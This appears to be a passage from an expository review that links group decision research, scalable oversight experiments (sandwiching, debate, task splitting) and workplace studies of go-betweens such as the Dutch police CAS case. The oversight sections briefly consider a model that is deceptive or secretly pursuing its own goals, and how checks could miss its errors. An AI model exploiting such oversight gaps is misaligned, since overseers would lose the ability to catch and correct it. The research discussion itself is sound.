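A third cause is that nobody else can confirm an unshared fact. The National Communication Association explains that listeners may not fully trust a fact they hear second-hand, so they respond with less enthusiasm, and the person who raised it may not mention it again. In three experiments, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, in *Mutual Enhancement*, found that people rated each other more positively for mentioning information they both had. A data scientist who is the only person to have compared a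 model's scores with the hospital's outcomes is at a disadvantage, because no one else in the room can confirm the result.

### What helped

Some obvious remedies have failed. Nicholson and colleagues list measures that improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision, including changing the group's size and making it accountable to an outside audience. Other measures improved only the exchange. When Greitemeyer and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate, the members mentioned more unshared facts but made no better decisions.

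Groups shared more information and made better decisions when they had to rank all the options, when a minority of members disagreed with the rest, or when everyone knew who had information about what. Job titles don't provide enough of that last kind of knowledge in a hospital, where a doctor needs to know whether a particular data scientist has checked the scores of her own patients. Nicholson and colleagues found that groups in a hiring task also exchanged information better and made better decisions when, before settling on a decision, they imagined that it had gone badly wrong and explained why.

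Holding back preferences made one of the largest differences. When Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt had face-to-face groups exchange facts before preferences, 40% found the best option, compared with 7% of groups that exchanged preferences first. This is in tension with Xu and colleagues' recommendation, in the skin study, that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see a model's. A doctor could do both by writing down her diagnosis and keeping it to herself until the data scientist has spoken, though writing it down may make her more inclined to defend it.

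### An AI in the group

Recent experiments have added a language model to the group as a facilitator, which keeps the discussion going without knowing the facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Microsoft researchers in which 281 groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Every member's own information favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message saying that people might have different information. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o.

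GPT-4o kept track of the pros and cons and addressed quiet members by name. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help. Yet only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those that saw the message. These differences could be due to chance.

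Alsobay and colleagues also worked out what each group would have chosen by counting the good and bad points that came up. With GPT-4o, 63% of groups would have chosen the best city, compared with 60% without help. So in many groups, enough facts came up to identify the best city, but the members chose another. They may reasonably have given some facts more weight than the researchers did. But their choices were much more closely related to the information about the city they had all initially preferred than to the information about the best one.

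A year later, an AI facilitator did improve decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose among candidates for a faculty job. After each message, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative, either in the group chat or in private messages to each member. In each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without the model.

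The groups still left most of their unshared information unsaid. Without GPT-5, they mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.9 when it wrote privately and 2.3 when it wrote to the group. The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant, yet the private messages improved decisions as much as the group messages did. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members already had the answer and persuaded the third.

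Several differences could explain why only the later facilitator worked. It used a newer model and argued against early agreement. The task was also easier, because the members did not all start by favouring the same wrong candidate and had exact instructions for scoring each one. Real decisions seldom come with a scoring rule, and Córdova and colleagues say it is an open question whether their facilitator would help when there is no correct answer to find.

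*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses hidden profiles to test how well a person leads a team of AI agents. The leader has to gather the team's information, manage the time and make the final decision.

None of these experiments paired a model expert with a domain expert or had a group decide whether to trust a model's output.

### A doctor and a data scientist

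An inflated risk score creates a situation much like a hidden profile. Everyone who opens the patient's record sees the 15%, so it is a shared fact, and it favours treatment. The correction, that the true risk is half as high, is unshared. The experiments give good reason to expect that a meeting about this patient will spend more time on the score than on the correction, even if everyone there is honest and wants the same thing, without the conflict of interest in Crawford and Sobel's theory.

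The 18% doesn't measure how often real teams go wrong, because psychologists build these tasks so that the shared facts mislead, and in a hospital they mostly don't. The participants were also usually strangers with a few minutes to talk, while a doctor can call the data scientist again the next day. Two people also have less to keep track of than five people with 30 facts. But the preference for shared information isn't limited to students. In *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons let senior business executives search for their own information about job candidates. The executives also mentioned common facts more than unique ones, though apparently for different reasons than people in laboratory studies.

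In other respects the hospital case is harder. Anyone can understand that a city has friendly residents, but the doctor and the data scientist may not understand each other's facts. If the data scientist says that "the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5", an experimenter would record that he had shared the fact, but the doctor may not realise that she should halve the scores. Likewise, if she tells him that a treatment is "well tolerated" and expects him to derive a threshold from that, he may not know how. The groups with GPT-4o often failed to use facts that every member understood, so a fact that only one person understands is even less likely to change a decision.

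The facts also combine differently than in a hidden profile, where each unshared fact counts for or against an option by itself, so the person who holds it can see that it is worth mentioning. In the earlier example, the data scientist's correction matters only at some action thresholds, so he can't tell whether it is worth raising. The doctor has no reason to mention her threshold if she thinks the scores are right. Asking both to share whatever seems relevant could therefore fail even if they comply. A safer routine would have both write down their figures in plain words before either proposes what to do.

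## Experiments in which people oversee AI outside their own competence

The doctor and the data scientist have the necessary facts between them. AI safety researchers worry about a harder case, where a model does work that none of its supervisors can check. Most scalable oversight methods deal with this by using AI to help the overseer.

The methods are hard to test when nobody can check the model's work. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching experiment as a way around this. The model is between non-experts, who know less about a task than it does, and experts, who know more. The non-experts supervise the model using the method being tested. They get no help from the experts, who only grade the result. If the non-experts do about as well as experts would have, the method has worked for that task.

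### Questioning one model

In the simplest method, the overseer questions the model and decides whether to accept its answer. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested this in an early sandwiching experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered hard multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. They could ask it to quote the passage behind an answer, argue for each option or criticise its own replies. The instructions warned that the chatbot tended not to contradict itself, so one mistake could affect all its later replies. They advised participants to reset it several times. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone.

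In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This casts doubt on the impression that participants were catching the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers suggest that a simple rule may explain some of the gain: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the chatbot's.

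A person who answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 65%. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. Following the rule, she scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%, without evaluating any arguments. But if the model's 75% includes every question she knows, the rule gives her only 75%. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink like this as models learn more.

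They therefore ran two studies with questions on subjects that participants were unlikely to know anything about, namely contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the model alone got 75% right. In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with an OpenAI chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still lower than if they had copied the model every time.

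Half of these participants first read arguments the model had written for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read the arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly, which is worse than a coin toss. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot happened to support the right answer this time. In another 40, the participant got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Questioning can therefore expose a mistake, but this often depends on the model being inconsistent. A model that was consistently wrong, or good at deception, would give the overseer much less evidence of its mistakes.

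### Confirmation bias

The second study gave people more time and an independent source of information. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before researching each question, they saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, and they knew that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also saw GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban verb. Those who saw the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. Ten other people did the research without any AI and got 73% right.

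The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. This differs from automation bias in that the participants did check GPT-4's output.

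A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming some of them may be only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that a right answer rests on five true claims and a wrong one on four true claims and one false one. The overseer starts out 75% sure that the answer is right. If she checks one claim at random and finds it true, she should become only slightly more confident, at 79%. If she checks four at random and they are all true, she can be 94% sure. But if she checks the four that are easiest to look up, and errors are always in the hardest one to look up, she should stay at 75%.

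Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that the model went wrong on questions where online sources are misleading too, in which case growing more confident was a reasonable mistake. The scores of the ten people without AI weakly suggest that seeing GPT-4's answers held some people back. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw its answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Most of the 106 scored close to the model's 75%. GPT-4 may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to this group at random.

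The results fit a pattern that Vaccaro and others found in a review, cited by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination tended to do better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Listening to two models argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposite answers over several rounds and a human or AI judge picks one. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument unaided might still recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

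In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who already hold a view. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also believe the false statement that American policy in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research on them. About half of the judges started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, judges instead questioned a single model told to defend one of the two statements.

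The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. The group sizes follow from the published percentages.

| Group | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 127 | 52% | 63% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% |
| Questioned one model | 80 | 51% | 49% |

In the two discussion groups, "after" means after the debate but before the discussion. Carro and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the improvement was statistically significant. But those judges started below 50%, so they would have gained nine points even if the debate had only made them doubt their beliefs and guess at random. Across all three debate groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Debate does seem to help, but the judges still chose the false statement about four times out of ten.

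The comparison with questioning one model is also less favourable to debate than it looks, because that model defended the false statement half of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored 50%. In practice, an overseer would normally ask a model for its best answer, as in Recchia and colleagues' studies. In 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than by consulting a modern model this way. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not include that comparison.

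Combining the judges' votes worked better than having them talk. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. This may be because the judges were all lay people who had read the same debate, so they had few new facts to tell each other, though voting could still average out their individual mistakes.

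Debate had mixed results when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may help explain such differences. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the first model's defence, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference in the other two. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

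In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models.

If the rule does hold for people, it is demanding. A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that case. A doctor who hears that her hospital's scores are twice the true risk can't test this at the bedside, so she must take it on trust, as Hardwig's layperson does. The objection would be more useful to her if it included something she could check herself, such as a list of last year's patients with a score of 15% and what happened to them.

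### Splitting the task into parts

Yin and colleagues' method divides the judging among specialists, but a task can also be split into parts small enough for one person to judge. Zhou, Xi and colleagues do this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) to help people without technical training specify a website. A model breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options for each one. She can answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care, and her answers shape the later questions. The model then writes a full list of requirements.

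The list contained 55% of what the user wanted when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. The share rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-5, and from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a language model simulated the users in these tests, and another language model scored the results.

The split in knowledge resembles the one in the hospital, because the user knows what she wants and the model has the technical knowledge to build it. A similar program might help a doctor set an action threshold without her having to know the formula. It would prompt her for the number of needless treatments she would accept to catch one more case, first with a mild drug and then with a harsher one.

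Splitting can also help someone check finished work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser checking an AI-written schedule for conflicts. She repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker's availability, and checks it against the records. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

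Suppose there are 20 requirements, the schedule violates five of them, and the organiser makes ten checks, each time picking at random from the full list. She will miss all five violations only about 6% of the time. If the schedule violates just one requirement, she will miss it 60% of the time. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding widespread errors than isolated ones. More checks would help, but she could also make a mistake on each one. If she wrongly fails 3% of the requirements that the schedule meets, she will reject a perfect schedule 26% of the time when she makes ten checks.

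Zhang and colleagues worked out when a series of small checks is more reliable than one large one, but did not test this with people. They cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### The objection from judgement and correlated errors

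Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that splitting work into parts may fail even if people check every part carefully. They examine a plan for AI agents to research whether the next, more powerful model is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals.

Their first point, mentioned earlier, is that experts may disagree about parts that call for judgement. For instance, somebody has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about the new one, and a mistake could undermine the whole estimate.

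They also point out that the parts of a task may share errors. Suppose five studies all favour the new model, and each result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Starting from even odds, five independent results raise the probability that the model is safe to 99.6%. If all five rest on the same assumption, so that they would succeed or fail together, they count as one result and the probability is only 75%. A person who checks each study separately might find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in treating the results as independent. Goldman makes the same point about experts who repeat each other.

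AI agents could make the problem worse, since copies of a model share their training and probably many of their mistakes. Human reviewers share biases too. A hospital could have the same problem without AI agents. If five tests of a risk score all use records that leave out patients readmitted elsewhere, all five will make the true risk look too low.

The paper itself concedes the most direct reply, which is that splitting is still useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole. It leaves open whether they can do so in AI safety research. Zhang and colleagues offer a stronger reply for some tasks, because their guarantees do not require independent checks. They require a limit on how often a check will pass a false claim, and the limit must hold whatever happened in earlier checks. For the schedule, picking requirements at random provides such a limit, because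 the AI can't know which one the organiser will check next. But nobody can state such a limit for judging how relevant an experiment is. The reply therefore works for schedules, calculations and records, but the objection still stands for questions of judgement.

The objection is also weaker where mistakes can be discovered safely. The paper notes that in most fields later results expose errors, whereas a wrong verdict on a very powerful model could lead to catastrophe before anyone noticed. A hospital can compare predicted readmissions with actual ones after a month. But if a score predicts heart disease over ten years, an error shared by all the tests could go unnoticed for a long time.

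### Overseers who know the field

Other studies have used overseers who knew the field but had little information about the model. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system, g-AMIE, in 60 simulated consultations. The system held text interviews with actors playing patients and was instructed not to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. One of 20 experienced primary care physicians later reviewed the case, edited the documents, and either authorised the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, a group of less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as g-AMIE under the same restrictions.

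The overseeing physicians authorised g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 56 of the 60 cases. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 49 cases according to an automated rating, so at least seven authorised messages came from cases where the diagnosis was wrong. Those messages may still have been appropriate, since the physician could have corrected the diagnosis or the message could rightly have sent the patient for tests. But independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their usual complaint was about the editing.

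Independent physicians judged that the overseers' editing made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 cases and improved them in four. By comparison, editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 cases handled by the less experienced physicians and in ten of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This matches the pattern in Vaccaro's review, because g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and the overseer had less to add.

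The overseers also often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the possible diagnoses. This saves the next reader time but is also a case of uncertainty absorption.

Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. The procedure was designed with an AI in mind, which put the human comparison groups at some disadvantage, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians. The overseers did not know whether a person or the AI had handled a case. That made the comparison fairer, but it also meant they couldn't look for mistakes typical of g-AMIE, even if somebody had told them what those were.

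People who know a field well may also be tempted to redo the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had graded in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, and one complained, "You still had to read everything." Many also found the work frustrating or boring.

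Some participants then considered checking only some of the answers, such as those with no points or full points, or those from students who had narrowly failed. To choose well, these domain experts wanted to know what a model expert would know, including the AI's strengths and weaknesses, how confident it was and how it had reached its grades. One participant said that it was hard to focus on overseeing the system because "you don't have much information about the system".

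A model expert might also have suggested checking a random sample. With 20 of the 82 answers to check, participants would have had a minute for each. If the AI had misgraded eight of the 82, the sample would have included at least one of those mistakes about 90% of the time. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the participants found, so the workshops can't show which approach works best.

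### Pairs of overseers

In all of these studies, the overseers lacked knowledge of the field or of the model, and none had a partner who could supply it. Carro and colleagues' judges worked in groups, but all were lay people. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having two expert AIs work out their disagreements together instead of defending fixed sides, which is closer to how a doctor and a data scientist would ideally talk. But both experts are models, and a weaker judge still makes the decision.

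Bowman and colleagues' result gives some reason to think that pairs would do well, if Recchia and colleagues are right that people gained by using knowledge the model lacked. But a multiple-choice question is an easy case, because either the person or the model can answer it alone. Deciding whether to treat a patient whose score is inflated is harder, because somebody has to combine the correction to the score with the threshold for treatment.

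Researchers could adapt the sandwiching experiment to test this. Pairs of one doctor and one data scientist would replace the non-experts, and other doctors and data scientists would work on the same cases alone. Few people have the expertise in both fields to grade the decisions, but researchers could use past patients whose outcomes are known. The pairs would also have to do better than someone who always accepted the model's output. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies did not.

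## Workplace studies of people who stand between developers and users

In all these studies, the experimenters decided who knew what and who talked to whom. In a real organisation, the people who build a model and the people who act on it may work in different buildings and rarely speak except through a go-between. Researchers have to spend months with the go-betweens to find out what happens to information about the model's uncertainty as it passes through them. The fullest account is Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes how one Dutch police station used predictions of where and when crimes would happen. She later published the case with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022).

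### The Crime Anticipation System

The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, divides the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, the developers assembled three years of data in 76 rows, about one for every two weeks. Each row contains 47 variables for predicting crime: 19 describe the population, such as the average house price, and 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The row also records whether the crime being predicted happened in that period.

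From these rows, the system fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model in which every variable has a weight. If p is the probability of a crime, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₇x₄₇,

where each x is the value of a variable and each w is its weight. Every week the system updates the model and draws a new map. A square appears in colour only if its probability is above a cut-off, and darker colours mean higher probabilities. So some of the uncertainty disappeared before anyone had opened the map, because it showed colours instead of probabilities and nothing at all for squares just below the cut-off.

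The model experts were a team of data scientists, which grew from three people in 2012 to about 20 in 2017. The domain experts were the police managers who decided where to send patrols. They did not want to use the system themselves, and one told a colleague, "You lost me at http." The intelligence officers worked between the two groups. Until then, they had searched police databases for colleagues, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to the managers.

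After a test in five cities, evaluators from the police academy suggested that the intelligence officers should explain to managers why the system predicted a crime. The data scientists agreed, but didn't think the officers needed to understand the model to do this. One said the officers didn't need to interpret its parameters because "they just get the maps". The officers would therefore have to explain predictions without knowing how the model made them.

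Waardenburg followed the intelligence officers for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed them for 565 hours and conducted 33 formal interviews with officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the intelligence work and taught new colleagues to use CAS. This closeness let her hear what the officers kept from their managers, though it may also have inclined her to see events from their side.

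### Messengers

At first the intelligence officers simply passed the predictions on. For the weekly overview, one of them had to select each of the week's 42 four-hour periods for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and type the results into a document. Each entry gave the type of crime, day, time and neighbourhood, but no longer included even the colour.

The officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true, and one assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers found the document too long, and one said that managers quickly ignored predictions that were too broad. The officers had passed on every prediction without saying how uncertain it was. If they had included the probabilities, a busy manager could at least have started with the most likely predictions.

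### Interpreters

The managers and the data scientists both wanted the officers to add more context, so the officers tried to learn about the model and about police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. One said that even the top three variables would help. Another, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained that what the police should do depended on the reason. If the model predicted burglaries because there had been many in the area, patrols could drive around there, but if it predicted them because the residents had money, the police would do better to warn the residents and get them to improve their locks.

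The data scientists supplied the list of variables but did not say which ones mattered most for a given prediction. They said the pattern recognition probably went beyond human reasoning. Waardenburg largely accepts that the model was opaque and describes the boundary between the model and the officers as impassable.

That seems too strong for a logistic regression, because the formula is a sum and a program can list its largest terms. If, compared with an average square, recent burglaries add 1.2 to one square's sum and house prices add 0.3, the burglaries multiply the odds of a crime there by 3.3 and the house prices by 1.35. Fred would then know to suggest a patrol. Such a list doesn't identify causes, and it can mislead when variables rise and fall together, as many facts about a neighbourhood do. But it is roughly the top three that his colleague had asked for. The problem may therefore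 have had more to do with the two departments meeting only twice a year than with the limits of human reasoning.

The officers also found what looked like faults in the model. People who come home to a burglary can often say only that it happened between, for example, 08:00 and 18:00. The officers worked out from police reports that CAS used the start of this period as the time of the burglary. If the burglary was equally likely at any time in those ten hours, there was only a 40% chance that it happened between 08:00 and 12:00, but CAS would treat that as certain. When the officers suggested another method, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". An officer also reported that CAS was predicting thefts from cars in places where cars were not allowed, and the lead developer answered that the location was a parking area. He may have been right, but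 in both cases the people who could have tested a possible correction heard about it and did not pursue it.

Patrol officers knew about another possible weakness in the data. In a separate chapter, Waardenburg describes how some of them changed or avoided work on the street because of the reporting it would involve. This probably affects the burglary data less than the data on public nuisance, which CAS also predicted, because victims report burglaries.

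The intelligence officers were more successful at learning about police work. They printed out predictions, discussed them with patrol officers, and found that managers wanted short, concrete advice. In Collins and Evans's terms, they acquired interactional expertise in policing but not in the model. They cut the overview from an average of 28 time periods to five, and from 56 locations to two. They also deleted predictions that made no sense to them, such as burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. This was questionable because the model had already taken recent burglaries into account, so the intelligence officers were counting the same evidence twice.

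The officers added details to the remaining predictions, such as outdated locks, a nearby centre for former convicts, or possible suspects. The police had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling. An officer who attached a suspect's name to a prediction reintroduced such data, and a manager could easily have thought the name came from the system. Managers no longer had to wonder why the model had predicted a crime, but the reason they received was often the officer's guess.

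### Curators

The managers liked the new advice and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. By then the officers trusted their own searches of the police databases more than they trusted CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for storing, labelling and analysing police reports. It calculated burglary times from the whole reported period instead of just its start, and the officers could see how it got its results. The tool described past crimes and made no predictions.

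The officers now based their advice on this tool. One said they first identified a problem themselves and then checked it against CAS, which "supports our judgment". This is a weak check if nobody follows up the cases where CAS disagrees. An example in the thesis, which compares the times of the week that each system highlighted, suggests there were many such cases.

| Crime | CAS | The officers' tool |
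|---|---|---|
| Home burglary | Monday and Thursday 12:00–16:00, Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Tuesday 13:00–14:00, Thursday 11:00–12:00 and 17:00–18:00, Sunday 00:00–01:00 |
| Car theft | Tuesday to Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Monday 08:00–11:00, Tuesday 14:00–15:00, Wednesday 00:00–02:00, 14:00–15:00, 17:00–18:00 and 20:00–22:00 |
| Public nuisance | Saturday and Sunday 00:00–04:00 | Thursday and Friday 22:00–00:00 |

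Only two of the tool's 12 periods fall within those of CAS. A few others come close, such as late Friday evening and the early hours of Saturday, but the two systems would often have led a manager to send patrols at different times.

Waardenburg writes that only the intelligence officers knew about this change and that the managers never noticed it. The head of the intelligence department told his staff, "We should keep these choices away from police management," because managers only needed a clear recommendation. The officers presented their advice on a single slide without giving its source. One manager still credited CAS with giving direction to police work, and the data scientists also believed that the officers were passing on the predictions. So the officers deliberately hid the change from the managers, but the managers had made this easy by asking for as little information as possible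 and looking at their phones while the officers explained.

This is an extreme case of uncertainty absorption. The managers received a recommendation with no probability or evidence and were wrong about where it came from. As March and Simon would expect, the officers also gained influence. Managers usually deployed patrols as the officers advised, and the officers began to see themselves as the managers' partners.

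### Whether policing got worse

The case doesn't show that the replacement led to worse decisions. The officers arguably handled burglary times better than the developers did, but a tool that only describes past crimes may miss patterns that a model with 47 variables would find.

By the station's own figures, burglaries fell by 47% in a year while the officers were acting as interpreters. The station won a national award, and its managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. But the fall may have had other causes. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. A station that wins a prize for the largest fall may also have had an unusually bad year before. Even if the officers' advice did prevent burglaries, it would be hard to credit CAS, because they had already deleted most of its predictions.

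The police could have tested the two systems by saving both sets of times and counting the crimes per hour in each. A raw count would have been misleading because the periods in the table add up to 44 hours for CAS and 18 for the officers' tool, and longer periods include more crimes by chance. Even with an hourly rate, a patrol that deters a burglar makes a correct prediction look wrong. The police could have avoided this problem by choosing at random which system to follow each week and comparing the total number of crimes, though it might have taken many weeks to detect a difference.

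It is also unclear how common such replacements are. Waardenburg studied one station, but she attended regional and national meetings of intelligence officers, and towards the end of her fieldwork the officers at these meetings agreed that they needed to replace the predictions. This suggests that the station was not unique, but it doesn't show how many others did the same. The police are also unusually hierarchical, and the three groups had little contact. A nurse who relays sepsis alerts is a go-between too, but the doctor who receives them can more easily ask her what they are based on.

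### Experts who questioned the model

Radiologists have an advantage over the intelligence officers because they can look at the same scan as the AI. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and determine bone age. In all three, the tools made the radiologists less certain, because the results often differed from their first judgement and came without explanation.

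Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They had developed ways of reconciling its findings with their own, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". This took considerable effort from people who were already overworked. Radiologists in the other two departments regularly ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection.

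The lung radiologists could question the AI even though nobody had explained its reasoning to them. Having a scan to check must have helped, but the other two departments had scans too, so the time and effort probably also mattered. With only three departments, each with a different diagnostic task, it is hard to separate the effect of these practices from that of the task or the tool. Using the AI's results also doesn't necessarily improve diagnoses, because radiologists are right to ignore a poor tool.

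Experts can also question a model while developers are still building it. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, a two-year study by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021), followed the developers of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers set out to keep hiring experts "out the loop", in line with the common claim that algorithms find truths in data that experts miss. But according to VU Amsterdam's summary, they ended up alternating between excluding and including the experts' knowledge.

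At the police station, CAS was already in use by the time the intelligence officers had questions about it, and its developers had little reason to reconsider their choices. The comparison supports involving domain experts early, which Waardenburg also recommends, but the two studies are not fully independent because Sergeeva and Huysman worked on both.

### What clinicians want to know

If nobody can be present to answer questions, developers could write down what users need to know. Mingels and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands what such a document should contain. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model had learned from, so they could judge whether it applied to their own patients. They also wanted performance figures that related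 to treatment decisions. One clinician reported being able to work out what the usual measures meant, but not whether a given figure was good.

Mingels and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without this information. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. When other researchers used it to help choose the first treatment, it produced inadequate recommendations.

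The AI experts said they could not write the warnings alone because developers without much clinical background struggle to judge which limitations are critical. Many of them also wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended range. Some clinicians objected that this was their decision, and one pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80. Age is indeed a crude guide to fitness, but only someone who knows the data can say how many frail people in their sixties it included.

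Everyone reviewed three existing formats for describing a model. They most liked the first page of Model Facts, a short summary designed for clinicians, but thought none of the three was sufficient.

Mingels and colleagues did not identify calibration as a theme in the interviews. Clinicians asked where the training patients came from and how many there were, and one wanted to use the number to estimate how good the model was. But a doctor could know both and still not discover that the scores in her own hospital are twice the true risk. Researchers therefore can't establish what clinicians need to know just by asking what they want to know, which is partly why Mingels and colleagues also interviewed AI experts. The clinicians who took part were probably more interested in AI than most, since 18 of the 26 invited declined, but they doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to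 read much about a model.

### Conflicting explanations

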